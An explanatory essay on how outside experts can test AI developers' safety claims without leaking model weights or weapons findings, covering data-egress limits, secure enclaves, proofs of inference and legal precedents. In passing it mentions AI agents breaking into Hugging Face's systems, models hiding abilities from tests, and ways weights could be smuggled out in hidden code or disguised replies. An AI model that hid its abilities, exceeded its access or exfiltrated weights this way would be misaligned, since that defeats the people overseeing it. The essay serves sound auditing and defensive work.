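In early May someone warned METR that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and possibly to get at leading AI models. METR then saw the hackers probe its public systems, using AI agents for much of the work. They tried stolen passwords and sent deceptive messages to staff. At about the same time, METR had accidentally left open a way to query the database behind its public website, and a bug in this feature could have given an outsider unpublished test results. The database was meant to hold data only on non-sensitive models, but METR had mistakenly included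 some output from sensitive ones.

An independent security researcher reported the bug to METR, which paid a reward. METR had taken the faulty feature offline when it first learned of the attack, but restored it a few days later without noticing the bug. The hackers had also tried this entry point, but METR saw no sign that they had found the bug, and thinks it highly unlikely that they could have located and downloaded the sensitive files without causing an error message. That conclusion is reasonable, though it depends on METR's own records. METR has since begun recording more of its database activity.

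METR's confidentiality rules are unusually careful, extending even to codenames in private chats, but they did little to prevent either incident because both began with ordinary software mistakes. METR has since hired a security lead and separated its public websites from its internal systems. An individual expert who keeps a developer's files at her own office could not easily do the same.

### How risk grows with the number of readers

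A simple model gives a rough idea of what each extra reader adds. Suppose each of n people has the same probability p of leaking during a case, and that one person's leak has no effect on another's. The chance that a particular person does not leak is 1 − p, and the chance that none of them does is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one leak is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each reader has a 1% chance of leaking the material, the chance of a leak is about 5% with 5 readers and 18% with 20. These figures are illustrative, because nobody has measured the chance per reader. When that chance and the number of readers are both small, the total risk is close to one multiplied by the other, so the nuclear commissioners were about right that risk grows in proportion to the number of readers.

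If 20 people read the secrets in a typical dispute, the ITC's rate of 4 breaches per 100 disputes suggests a p of about 0.2%. The 20 is an assumption, and the rate covers only the leaks that someone noticed. It also describes people whose work involves publishing documents based on the secrets. An expert who reads in a closed room and files nothing would have fewer chances to include secrets in a public document by mistake.

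The model assumes that leaks happen independently, but often they don't. Suppose 20 experts read a developer's logs on one server, and the only risk is a 1% chance that a hacker breaks in. The chance of a leak is then 1%, whether there are 5 experts or 20. The formula would give 18% for 20 experts because it counts the break-in as a separate 1% risk for each of them.

A more realistic model includes both kinds of risk. If s is the chance that the shared system fails, the chance of a leak becomes 1 − (1 − s)(1 − p)^n. Suppose, again only for illustration, that s is 5% and p is 0.1%. With 20 experts, the chance of a leak is 6.9%. Removing 15 of them cuts it to 5.5%, while keeping all 20 and halving the risk from the shared system cuts it to 4.4%. A developer that concentrates on limiting the number of experts may therefore be addressing the smaller risk. The ITC's current terms address the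 shared risk by forbidding readers to put secrets on any shared system that unauthorised people can use.

People who work together tend to miss the same mistakes. The 18 lawyers who missed the footnote produced one leak between them, because they all relied on the same document and partly on each other. In a 2023 case, two lawyers in turn emailed drafts containing secrets to a group that included someone without access. Five colleagues with access also received the emails, but none of them noticed the problem, and it took 20 days for one of the firms to notice. Having more readers can help catch mistakes, but only if someone is assigned to check for them.

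### The risk that is already there

An AI developer's secrets can leak even if no outside expert has access to them, because employees and contractors use them every day and hackers attack the developer's systems. In January 2026 a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing confidential files about the company's AI computing systems. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and taken details of its technology from employees' discussions.

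There are no good figures comparing how often insiders and admitted outsiders leak. The ITC's counts exclude leaks by its own staff, who are subject to separate laws rather than protective orders. They also exclude a company's leaks of its own secrets, because a company doesn't breach an order by publishing its own information.

The formula can still show how the two risks combine. Suppose 200 of a developer's staff can read a set of logs, and each has a 0.1% chance of leaking them in a year. The chance of at least one leak that year is about 18%. Adding five outside experts with a 1% chance each would raise it to about 22%. If only 10 staff could read the logs, the same five experts would raise the chance from about 1% to about 6%.

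The outside experts add 4 or 5 percentage points to the chance of a leak whether many or few people already have the material, so a developer can't be told to ignore that risk just because its own staff pose a larger one. Keeping the experts out protects less when hundreds of people already have the material, because it may well leak anyway. When very few people have it, as might be true of the most dangerous biology results, the experts could become the main risk.

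The risk of a leak also depends on where the experts work. If the virologist reads the logs on the developer's own machines, one more person has access to an existing system. But if the developer sends the logs to her lawyers, attackers have a second system to attack, perhaps with much weaker defences. The attacks on METR show that criminals already target organisations that AI companies give access to.

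### Who is afraid of a judge?

Penalties work best on people whom a court can identify and who have something to lose. A lawyer who breaks an order can lose the case, her clients and her licence. Quinn Emanuel's partners had a strong reason to improve their redactions after paying $2 million. An expert usually has no licence to lose, but she may lose future work, and a judge can fine or jail her.

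Even these threats do not deter everyone. Egilman and Lambert acted under their own names because they believed publication mattered more than obeying the court order. A penalty can deter someone like that only if they fear it more than they value publication, and by the time a court imposes it, the material is already public.

A thief has no licence to lose and expects to stay anonymous. METR, for example, has not named the person who spent its credits. A foreign intelligence service can ignore an American court, and it would rather break into an expert's computer than persuade her to talk. She might obey every rule and never learn that someone had copied her files. A signed undertaking can't prevent this kind of theft, so developers have to rely on physical and technical barriers to protect material that criminals or governments would work hard to steal, above all a model's weights.

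## Can an expert test model weights without being able to take them?

The developer can keep the model's weights on its own machines and let the virologist prompt the model, run programs on it or retrain it there. A hacker then can't steal the weights from her, because she never receives a copy. How much of this access she needs depends on the claim she wants to test.

### Which claims can questions alone settle?

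In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, three researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford measured what an auditor gains from deeper access to a model. They used a "probe", a small neural network trained to do one audit task, to stand in for the auditor. They varied how deep the probe's access to the model went, how many queries it could make and how large the probe was, and ran each combination 64 times.

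In one task, the probe estimated how differently a model treats two groups of people on average. The researchers trained 1,650 small models and gave the probe between 4 and 100 answers per estimate. With a reasonably large probe, more answers cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while seeing the model's internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap is the difference between two averages of the model's answers, so more answers are usually enough to estimate it.

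Access mattered much more when the developer might cheat. In another task, the developer sometimes replied to a query with the model's answer to a different one. A probe given only the model's yes-or-no answers did no better than guessing, however many queries it made. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, its average score rose by 0.08 when it had access to the raw number behind each answer, and by another 0.11 when it had access to the model's internal layers. Faking all the calculations that led to an answer is harder than swapping the answer itself. These models were tiny, with five inputs each, so the size of the gain may not carry over to a chatbot.

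The third task did use chatbots, four open-weight models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The probe had to tell whether a reply was a lie. With 3,000 example conversations and no access to the model's internals, it scored 0.90 on average. With access to one internal layer, it scored 0.92 using only 100 examples and 0.98 using 3,000. Further layers added almost nothing for most of the models, so a developer could often offer only one. But the best-equipped probes fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lie they had not been trained on, so an expert shouldn't rely on such a probe to conclude that a model isn't hiding its abilities.

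The virologist's requests would vary in the same way.

| Claim | What she needs to test it |
|---|---|
| The public product refuses dangerous requests | Queries to the product |
| The model gives no more help with virology than an earlier one | Queries to both models without their safeguards |
| Nobody could cheaply retrain the model to help with a weapon | Fine-tuning, which means training the model further on examples she chooses |
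| The model isn't hiding an ability during tests | Activations, the numbers inside the model as it works out an answer, and probably fine-tuning |
| Safety training removed dangerous knowledge and did not just teach the model to refuse | Checkpoints from before and after that training |

The three researchers did not test fine-tuning or checkpoints, so there are no comparable numbers for the last three rows. They cite an earlier experiment in which several teams looked for an objective that a model had been trained to hide. Teams with the weights and training data found it, but a team that could only send queries did not.

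### Working on the developer's machines

In the simplest arrangement, the expert works at a computer that the developer owns and supervises, much as in a source-code room. METR's team at Anthropic works roughly this way. Anthropic is also working with the consulting firm Accenture and with SecureBio, whose virology test the virologist might well want to use.

An expert in this position can learn almost anything the developer's staff could show her. The developer has to trust her to keep whatever appears on her screen secret, and she has to trust that its machines are running the right model. The developer can also see every question she asks, so it learns what she suspects before she writes her report.

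Working on site doesn't guarantee access to the model, either. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, three outside researchers spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices, according to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* They were limited to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved.

With a restricted interface, the expert stays outside and sends in a program. The developer's system runs the program beside the weights and returns only certain kinds of result. Those results might not need to contain much data. In the lie-detection study, the probe used 256 numbers per reply to summarise one internal layer, so 3,000 replies would produce 768,000 numbers, or about three megabytes. The developer could send the expert that file, or run her probe on its own machines and send only the scores. She could also submit training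 examples, have the system retrain a copy of the model, and then question the copy.

The developer reveals less this way, but it has to make sure the expert's program doesn't copy out the weights. Its engineers could read the program first, though they would then know exactly how she plans to attack their claim. They might also miss code that leaks weights, because a skilled programmer can hide data in the last digits of an ordinary-looking table. Limiting how much data leaves would protect the weights even if nobody spots such code. The expert still has to trust the developer to run her program unaltered on the right model.

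### How long would the weights take to leave?

The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, would take up two terabytes, or two million megabytes. Copying them at one megabyte a second would take two million seconds, or about 23 days. At ten kilobytes a second, it would take more than six years.

A thief would probably compress the weights first. Developers often store a model in four bits per parameter rather than sixteen, which loses some accuracy but shrinks the file to a quarter of its size. The limit should therefore be strict enough to prevent theft of the compressed version.

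| Limit on outgoing data | Full weights, 2 terabytes | Compressed weights, 0.5 terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 megabyte a second | 23 days | 6 days |
| 10 kilobytes a second | 6.3 years | 1.6 years |
| 10 megabytes a day | 548 years | 137 years |

A limit of ten megabytes a day would allow more than a million words of English, far more than the virologist could read, and the three-megabyte file of activations would fit too. Such a strict limit would therefore hinder her work very little. It has to cover every route out of the system, including error messages and backups, and apply to all the expert's accounts together.

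Anthropic has adopted upload limits for this reason, according to Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues. They point out that a public chatbot is much harder to limit than a single expert, because servers that answer customers now produce about a terabyte of text a day. Someone who had taken over those servers could in theory disguise the two terabytes of weights as ordinary replies and get them all out in two days. As a defence, they propose using the random seed, the number that determines which word the model picks when several are plausible. A checker who knows the seed can run the model again and flag text that it would almost certainly not have written.

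Limits on outgoing data protect weights only because weights are so large. A three-kilobyte description of a new training method, or an equally short dangerous answer about a virus, would leave in a third of a second at the six-year speed, or the expert could just memorize it. A limit also does not fully prevent a rival from training its own model on the tested model's answers, although ten megabytes a day would give the rival less data than an ordinary business account would.

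### When the test is secret too

The developer won't hand over the weights, and the virologist also has good reasons to keep her test secret. If the developer sees her questions, it can train its next model on the answers, or train it to refuse those questions and little else. Either would make her test useless. Some biology questions are also hazardous in themselves, because they point to the step that an attacker should work on.

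A secure enclave is hardware that runs a computation while hiding the data and code from the machine's operator. It could let the two sides combine their secrets without showing them to each other:

1. Both sides read the evaluation program and agree on what it may output, for example a score for each topic.
2. The chip loads the program and issues a signed statement that identifies the exact software it is running. It signs with a key that the manufacturer built in. This step is called remote attestation.
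3. Each side checks the statement and then sends its secret in encrypted form. The developer sends the weights, and the virologist sends the questions and marking scheme.
4. The chip decrypts both, runs the test and releases only the agreed output.

Modern processors and some AI chips already support attestation, according to the *AViD Workshop 2026* page from FAR.AI, a research organisation. Irregular, a security company, has published design principles with Anthropic for running models in this kind of hardware to protect both the weights and users' data. The non-profit OpenMined has piloted an evaluation inside an enclave with its PySyft software, which lets people run approved programs on data they can't see. The pilot used a small model, so it provides little evidence about how well the method would work for a model that has to be spread over many chips.

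An enclave takes much less computation than the cryptographic proofs described below, because the chip runs the model in more or less the usual way. But both sides have to trust the chip's manufacturer. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) says this means trusting the manufacturer's master keys, the chip's built-in software, and the chip's resistance to attacks that infer secrets from side effects such as timing. It adds that the method works only on certain chips, which don't include Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium. A challenger might also worry that the developer is one of the manufacturer's biggest customers.

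*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a design that relies less on any one supplier. The developer records what its computers do and gives the checker only hashes of those records, which are short codes that would no longer match if anyone altered the records. The checker can later pick records at random, and the developer must load them into a sealed evaluation machine that produces a report in an agreed format. The two sides guard against tampering by repeating calculations on separate equipment and physically monitoring the site. The design would suit two governments that expect each other to cheat, but it would require a lot of equipment for one lawsuit.

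Releasing only scores makes it harder to find faults. Rodriguez and colleagues, for example, could explain the failures in the 2025 laboratory trial only by reading notebooks and conversations. The virologist should therefore also ask for some full answers, perhaps a random sample plus the ones her marking scheme finds hardest to classify. The developer would learn some of her questions, so she should save others for a later model.

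### Proving which model answered

A cryptographic proof can remove the need to trust a chip maker. The developer first publishes a commitment, a code that ties it to one set of weights without revealing them. The developer can then prove that those weights produced a given answer to a given question. Anyone can check the proof on an ordinary computer, and a "zero-knowledge" proof reveals nothing else about the weights.

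For years this took too much computation to use on large models. An earlier system, zkLLM, took up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters. In March 2026, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) still called the overhead of existing systems "prohibitive" and proposed proofs with less overhead that check only samples of the computation.

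Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a much faster system, in November. FlashProve is meant to protect users from a service that secretly substitutes a cheaper model, or from an attacker who changes the replies in transit. The paper also suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development. The researchers tested FlashProve on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, whose weights anyone can download. The model has 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion of them for each token, a word or piece of a word.

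Later that month, *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) described another system, which handles smaller models but longer texts. The figures below come from *Sable* and from *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026).

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion in use at a time | 32 billion parameters |
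| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Cost compared with running the model | 72 times, or 94 under the heaviest load | 41 to 50 times |
| Size of a proof | 19 megabytes for 1,024 tokens | 141 megabytes for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check it on one processor thread or core | 21 seconds | 19 seconds |
| What it covers | By default, one token | Every token, the random choices and where the reply stopped |
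| Are the weights hidden? | Yes | No, about 19,000 proofs would reveal them |

The two figures are only roughly comparable, because each team measured against its own way of running the model. Either is low enough for an audit. A single high-end chip running FlashProve processes about 110 tokens a second, so it could finish a test of 1,000 exchanges, each 1,024 tokens long, in under three hours. Solberg puts the price of one 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents.

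The length limit is a bigger problem, because a detailed laboratory plan could easily run past 1,024 tokens (about 750 words, including the question). FlashProve's default setting also confirms only that one token was the model's top choice given the preceding text. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but against a looser standard. This setting doesn't check the random choices that a chatbot normally makes between plausible words, and it still passes a reply that someone has cut short.

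Sable avoids these gaps, but each proof leaks a little information about the weights. This doesn't matter if the weights are already public. A developer with secret weights would have to either limit the number of proofs or wait for the zero-knowledge version that Solberg plans.

Both systems also prove results for models that differ slightly from those companies run today. A proof needs exact arithmetic, but AI chips normally use rounded decimal numbers. The rounding can change with the order of the calculations, so the same model may give different answers to the same question. Both teams therefore converted their models to whole numbers. The most likely next token differed between FlashProve's converted model and the usual version at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. For Sable, it differed at 13.7%. On a general-knowledge exam, two of the three models converted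 for Sable scored within 1.6 percentage points of the originals.

A difference of that size hardly matters if the virologist wants to know how capable a model is, but it matters more if she wants a proof about a reply a customer has already received, because the honest developer's whole-number version might have chosen a different word. The developer could avoid this by serving the whole-number version to customers. Solberg built software that does this, and with 32 conversations at once it produced text at 79% of the speed of a common compressed format.

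Song instead checks random samples of the original calculations, allowing for rounding. At his default settings, a provider could get just under half of the computation wrong and still pass. He chose these settings to catch wholesale substitution, such as sending a request to a cheaper model, and stricter settings require more computation. His main full proof took 450 seconds of chip time for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, far smaller than the models in the table.

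Users of FlashProve still have to trust its software. The team used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to show that the protocol is sound. But according to Pogorelec, the team does not promise that the technical paper, the protocol checked in Lean and the software people run all match. Somebody has to compare them by hand. The code is public, so an opposing expert could do that or hire a cryptographer to do it.

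### Is this the model people use?

An expert may thoroughly test the wrong model. A developer could show her a weaker version, perhaps by accident, or change the public model the week after she leaves. Song lists cheaper substitutes that are hard to notice from a single reply: a smaller model at busy times, more heavily compressed weights, skipped layers, a shorter memory of the conversation, or less time to reason. SecureBio's repeated tests detected a change in one Anthropic model, but querying a model this way can't show whether the weights changed or only a filter did.

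Proofs could link the model the virologist tests to the one the public uses. The developer would publish its commitment before the audit and attach proofs to the virologist's answers showing that they came from the committed model. Afterwards, it would have to prove the same for a random sample of its replies to the public. If the developer knew in advance which replies it would have to prove, it could use the committed model for only those. It should therefore hand over a hash of every reply before an outsider chooses the sample.

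The sample can be fairly small. If a developer uses a different model for a fraction f of its replies, the chance that k randomly chosen replies include at least one of them is 1 − (1 − f)^k. If the developer did this for 1% of replies, a sample of 300 would catch it about 95% of the time. Proving one reply in every 10,000, at 72 to 94 times the normal cost, would raise the developer's computing bill by less than 1%.

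Developers have their own reason to want such a system, since it would also reveal tampering by an employee or intruder. But they don't have to offer one, and a court could order something simpler. A neutral specialist, like the administrator who ran the computers in the Toyota cases, could calculate a hash of the weights file on the expert's machine and on a few of the servers that answer customers. If the hashes match, the files are the same. The specialist would have to choose the servers without warning and confirm that they were handling customers' requests. A sworn statement from the developer's engineers would cost less, and would give them a strong reason to check before they sign.

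Even if the weights match, the tested model may behave differently from the public chatbot, whose behaviour also depends on its hidden instructions, filters and tools. The virologist also wants a version without safeguards, which no customer ever sees. If the developer only has to switch off its filters, the weights stay the same and the hashes will still match. But if it has to train a separate version that doesn't refuse, the hashes will differ, and she would need to see how it made that version or do the retraining herself, starting from weights that match the public ones.

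### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which rank audits by how much the auditor has to take on trust. At the lowest level, AAL-1, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and mostly assesses a particular system. They regard this as the best of current practice and recommend it as the minimum for all leading developers. At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and examines the company as a whole. They want the most advanced developers to reach AAL-2 soon.

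Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that AAL-3 and AAL-4 were not yet feasible, technically or organisationally, but recommended that leading companies start trying out methods for both. At AAL-4, an auditor could rule out any deception serious enough to change the conclusions. FlashProve appeared ten months later and provides part of what was missing, but a proof about a model's answers can't reveal a test result that the company didn't disclose.

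An opposing expert can't get the AAL-4 assurance she would want, but she could soon verify a narrower claim almost completely, even if the developer wanted to cheat. She could confirm that a set of 300 answers came from the weights that the company serves to customers, which would stop the developer from dismissing her results as a test of some other model.

Her findings would also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as the company changes its systems, and they want findings to expire automatically once the assumptions behind them no longer hold. If the developer had to publish a new commitment whenever it changed the weights, anyone could see which day the model she tested went out of use.

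## How can experts check findings that would help build weapons?

Locked rooms and limits on outgoing data control what an expert takes away, but they don't help if her conclusion is itself dangerous. Suppose the virologist asks a model for a way to make a virus more harmful and reports publicly that its answer would work. Anyone who already has the same answer from the model, but didn't know whether to trust it, would learn that it works. If she reports that the answer fails at a particular step, they would learn what to fix.

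Judges and government advisers have dealt with similar problems in checking hazardous findings, involving a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb, two papers on bird flu and an expert's report on voting machines.

### The hydrogen bomb article

In February 1979 *The Progressive*, a small left-wing American magazine, asked the Department of Energy to check the accuracy of a draft article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, a freelance journalist with no security clearance, had pieced the design together from published sources, interviews and visits to weapons plants. He wanted to show that official secrecy was stifling debate about nuclear weapons. Officials replied that parts of the article were secret and offered to help rewrite them. The editors decided to publish it unchanged, so the government sued.

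In *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), the government relied on a doctrine known as "born secret". Judge Robert Warren explained that the Atomic Energy Act restricts all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons unless the government has released them. The government read this to include an idea that a private citizen works out alone, from the moment he has it.

Much of the case depended on whether a competent physicist could already find Morland's ideas in a library. Hans Bethe, a Nobel laureate who had helped design the first atomic bombs, said in a sworn statement for the government that the public literature did not contain them. Theodore Postol, a physicist at a government laboratory, swore for the magazine that an encyclopedia article would lead a physicist to the same conclusions. Showing convincingly that a secret is easy to work out means writing the secret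 down, and Postol had to write out his reasoning to prove his point. According to *The United States vs. The Progressive*, a collection of extracts from the sworn statements, the government had that part of his evidence placed in the court's secret file. It did the same with most of a statement by Ray Kidder, a weapons physicist who also supported the magazine.

The magazine's lawyers obtained clearances and attended the closed hearings, but they could not tell their clients what they heard. Morland and the editors refused clearances because they would have had to sign agreements limiting what they could publish. Two of their expert witnesses also refused on principle, and the Justice Department would not clear three others before the main hearing. None of the five could legally read the article they were testifying about. Kidder could read it because he already worked at the Lawrence Livermore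 weapons laboratory. The magazine was lucky that an insider would publicly contradict the government's experts, and a challenger to an AI developer can't count on that.

Warren considered appointing a panel of experts to advise him, but thought it would only give him more opinions. He found that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, though it could help a medium-sized country avoid "blind alleys" and get a hydrogen bomb sooner. He accepted that blocking publication would seriously infringe press freedom, but reasoned that a court could later correct a mistaken ban, while nobody could reverse a nuclear war. He offered to send the dispute to five mediators with clearances, including two senior weapons scientists, who would have 10 days to settle the wording. The two sides did not agree to this, and he blocked publication on March 26.

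Scientists at Argonne, the laboratory where Postol worked, complained to a senator that the government's public statements during the lawsuit had confirmed that Morland's design was substantially correct. Until then, a reader would have had to decide whether to trust a journalist who had taken five undergraduate courses in physics and chemistry.

The magazine's editor, Erwin Knoll, had to be more careful than the government. In a talk recorded by Minnesota Public Radio (1979), he said the court order stopped him from saying whether a newspaper's article on thermonuclear weapons was accurate. Because he knew the government's objections, his confirmation could have shown readers that a reporter's guess was right.

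In September another newspaper printed a letter by Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer who collected information about nuclear weapons as a hobby. The letter included a design he had worked out from public sources. The government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* published Morland's article in November, after the court had delayed it by about six months. This kind of secret lasts only until someone else works it out. If the secret is an AI model's answer, someone may be able to get it just by asking the model the same question.

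### Two papers on bird flu

The Federation of American Scientists had warned Warren that recombinant DNA, which is made by combining genes from different organisms, might one day create a similar conflict between secrecy and debate. In 2011 such a conflict arose over the H5N1 bird-flu virus. Research groups led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States had made versions of the virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists often use to study how flu might spread between people. The groups sent their papers to the journals *Science* and *Nature*.

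The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent panel of experts, whether the papers were safe to publish. The members read both manuscripts in full. In December 2011 they recommended publishing the main findings without the details that would let someone copy the work.

The NSABB's members changed their minds three months later. According to the board's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the researchers had by then presented unpublished data at a World Health Organization meeting and revised their papers. The members read the new versions, heard a classified security briefing, saw unpublished data on how the virus was spreading, and questioned the researchers. They voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some revision. Medical Xpress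 (2012) reports that the director of the National Institutes of Health announced in April that full publication could go ahead.

The majority thought the mutations did not appear to produce a virus that was both highly deadly and able to spread through the air between ferrets, and concluded that the papers would not enable misuse in the near term. The six dissenters had the same evidence about Fouchier's paper but called its data "immediately and directly enabling".

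If the government had relied on one cleared expert, the answer could have depended on which member it picked. The first vote also shows the danger of having experts judge a document without enough access to the people who wrote it. The virologist should be able to ask the developer's staff follow-up questions, even about answers she can read in full.

The NSABB's members disagreed, and the board published the vote and each side's main reasons. This let outsiders see how uncertain the judgement was without learning the details that worried the dissenters. A tribunal could do the same after a closed hearing about an AI model.

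The US government originally planned to give the missing details to selected scientists who needed them, for example to look for the same mutations in wild birds, but it never found a workable way to do this. The NSABB blamed complex questions, many of them legal. Export law was one difficulty, because the Dutch government required Fouchier to get a licence before sending his revised paper abroad.

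Choosing the scientists would also have been hard. Laboratories in many countries monitor bird flu, and a short list would have kept the information from some of the places most likely to have an outbreak. The board feared that other countries would stop cooperating if the United States seemed to be withholding something useful to public health. A court's task is easier when it only has to admit one or two named experts for one dispute.

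### The report on Georgia's voting machines

An expert for the plaintiffs in *Curling v. Raffensperger* found flaws that other people urgently needed to fix. Voters and a campaign group had sued Georgia in 2017 over the security of its elections. The state later bought Dominion touchscreen machines that print a paper ballot with the voter's choices, and Judge Amy Totenberg ordered officials to let the plaintiffs' experts test one.

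In July 2021, J. Alex Halderman, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, finished a report on ways an attacker could install software on voting machines to change people's votes. The report went to the court under seal. Other states used the same machines, but he could not warn them without permission.

Halderman asked to send the report to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US agency that helps protect elections from hacking. Totenberg agreed in February 2022. CISA reviewed the findings and that June published a list of nine vulnerabilities with advice on reducing the risk. It said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited them in an election. The public got a lightly redacted version of Halderman's report in June 2023, almost two years after he finished it.

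Dominion had meanwhile hired MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, which concluded that the attacks were impractical. MITRE had assessed them without testing a machine and had assumed that election officials strictly controlled access to the equipment. Once its report was public too, more than two dozen specialists disputed that assumption and urged MITRE to withdraw the report. They could do this because both sides had published their reasoning, even though some of Halderman's technical details were missing.

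The release to CISA was a good compromise because the agency could act on the findings and received them before potential attackers did. But getting permission took about seven months. A court could avoid that delay by naming a suitable agency in its first order.

Secrecy also makes more sense when it gives someone time to fix the fault. Election officials can update a voting machine, though Georgia chose not to install Dominion's new software before the 2024 election. An AI developer can change or withdraw a model on its own servers. If the developer has already released the weights, it can't repair other people's copies, so secrecy only gives it time to warn people.

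### Who sees the weapons tests of AI models?

AI developers generally publish scores and a conclusion. Anthropic, for instance, has published Claude's scores on SecureBio's virology test and compared them with those of scientists working within their own specialities. It cautioned that a quiz can't show whether the knowledge is useful in practice. One of its risk reports devotes about seven pages to novel chemical and biological weapons, including the models' abilities, the company's safeguards and its overall risk estimate. Readers don't see the full answers that models give in the most realistic tests.

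Reed and colleagues note that several developers already share many details with organisations such as national AI safety institutes. Like the developers, those institutes have good reason not to publish a dangerous answer. Their involvement helps a challenger mainly if they say which claims they checked and whether they agreed with them.

SecureBio helped write several of the automated biology tests that Anthropic used for its Mythos Preview model, according to *SecureBio*, a third-party summary. It has also assessed an Anthropic risk report using non-public data and the company's answers to its questions. Mueller and Donoughe (2026) report in *2025 in Review* that SecureBio's AI team tripled in size in 2025 and now concentrates on whether a model would "meaningfully expand harmful biological capabilities". SecureBio is well qualified to review such tests, but people who helped write a test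 may not notice what it leaves out. A challenger should ask for at least one reviewer who did not help design the test.

Tests of AI models for nuclear risks are even more secret, because the born-secret doctrine, which treats nuclear weapons information as classified from the moment it is created, can cover a model's answer about bomb design. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the US nuclear arsenal, has tested Claude for nuclear risks since 2024. Anthropic said in 2025 that the agency gave it only high-level results and guidance. The developer therefore lacks some of the evidence, and ordering it to disclose what it has would not give the challenger that part.

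The two organisations also built a filter for nuclear conversations. The NNSA supplied a list of warning signs that Anthropic's staff could use without security clearances, and Anthropic tested the filter on invented conversations, so neither had to hand over its most sensitive data. In early tests, the filter sorted about 96% of these conversations correctly. A challenger could examine a filter built this way without reading a weapon design, but would have to trust that the NNSA chose the right warning signs.

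A finding about weapons risk can depend on a few people's judgement, as a recent Anthropic model shows. Before releasing Mythos 5.1, the company concluded that it could not replace the rare expertise a well-funded team needs to develop a new chemical or biological weapon. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside critique based on public evidence, agrees that the model probably could not. But it estimates that the expert exercises behind this conclusion may have involved fewer than ten people, with only three judging how much the model helped with chemical weapons. Anthropic had disclosed no outside assessment of this risk for Mythos 5.1, though it had given outsiders a similar version of the model to test for other risks.

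### What STREAM asks developers to report

STREAM, the reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, gives developers a checklist for describing chemical and biological tests. It has 28 criteria in six categories:

- how the test relates to a real threat
- how the developer built and marked it
- how hard the testers tried to bring out the model's abilities
- how the model performed
- how people or other models performed for comparison
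- how the developer interpreted the results

A developer can share most details of a test without publishing a dangerous question or answer. It can report how many questions there were, who marked the answers, how often the markers disagreed, and how long the model had to work on each task. Experts need these details to interpret the score. For example, a model may score low only because the testers gave it too little time.

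The critique of the Mythos 5.1 tests uses this kind of detail. In one biological design task, the human participants were told to spend no more than two to three hours, while the model had limited time to use software tools and an allowance of one million tokens. The critics estimated that those tokens cost about $50 and that suitable scientists are paid $150 to $250 an hour. They estimated that the people had 2 to 10 times the model's resources, so the test may have understated what the model could do. Anthropic could respond by rerunning the test with larger allowances and publishing how the score changed, without having to show the design task to anyone outside the company.

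Readers can't use STREAM to check whether a developer followed the method the developer reported using. To resolve a dispute over whether the markers understood the model's answers, readers would need to see the answers themselves.

### Four ways to let a challenger test the claim

The developer and the virologist could use any of four arrangements, or combine them.

| Arrangement | What the challenger gains | What stays unchecked |
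|---|---|---|
| Sealed annex for cleared experts | An expert on her side can criticise the actual answers | Outsiders can't test the expert's reasons |
| Harmless stand-in tasks | Anyone qualified can repeat the test and publish everything | Whether results on the stand-in apply to the dangerous task |
| Repetition by a second cleared team | A check on mistakes and unusual judgements | Errors in material or assumptions that both teams share |
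| Scores and methods without content | Outside specialists can criticise how the developer ran the test | Whether the questions were suitable and the marking was right |

The virologist could publish a short conclusion and put her reasons in a sealed annex. Brundage and colleagues propose something similar for audits, in which a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive material at the company, and the full report goes to the company's board and sometimes to regulators. In a legal dispute, the judge and the developer's experts would also read the annex. Those experts would have the knowledge to find her mistakes and a strong reason to look for them.

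She could mark which of her criticisms depend on non-public evidence, as METR tries to do with its conclusions in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Readers would then know which ones they could check for themselves.

The two sides should agree on the form of the public conclusion before the expert sees the results. For example, she might state whether the model completed more than half of a large set of tasks that the developer said were beyond it. An attacker would learn little from this about any single answer, whereas a statement such as "Method 12 would work" would be far more dangerous. Agreeing on the form early also makes it harder for a developer to call a sentence hazardous only because it is embarrassing.

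A stand-in task uses a harmless organism or problem that requires similar skills. The 2025 laboratory trial with novices used one, and later researchers could re-examine its notebooks without a weapons clearance. But results on a stand-in can overstate or understate a model's ability on the real task. A model trained without the most dangerous material might do well on the harmless version and fail on the real one. Another might do better on the real one, because scientists have written more about a notorious virus than about its obscure relatives.

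A cleared team could measure this gap by writing a small set of paired questions, one harmless and one dangerous in each pair, testing models on both, and publishing only how closely the scores agreed. If the scores matched closely for several models, uncleared experts could rely on the harmless questions, but the team would need to repeat the comparison for new models because a developer might change how it filters its training data.

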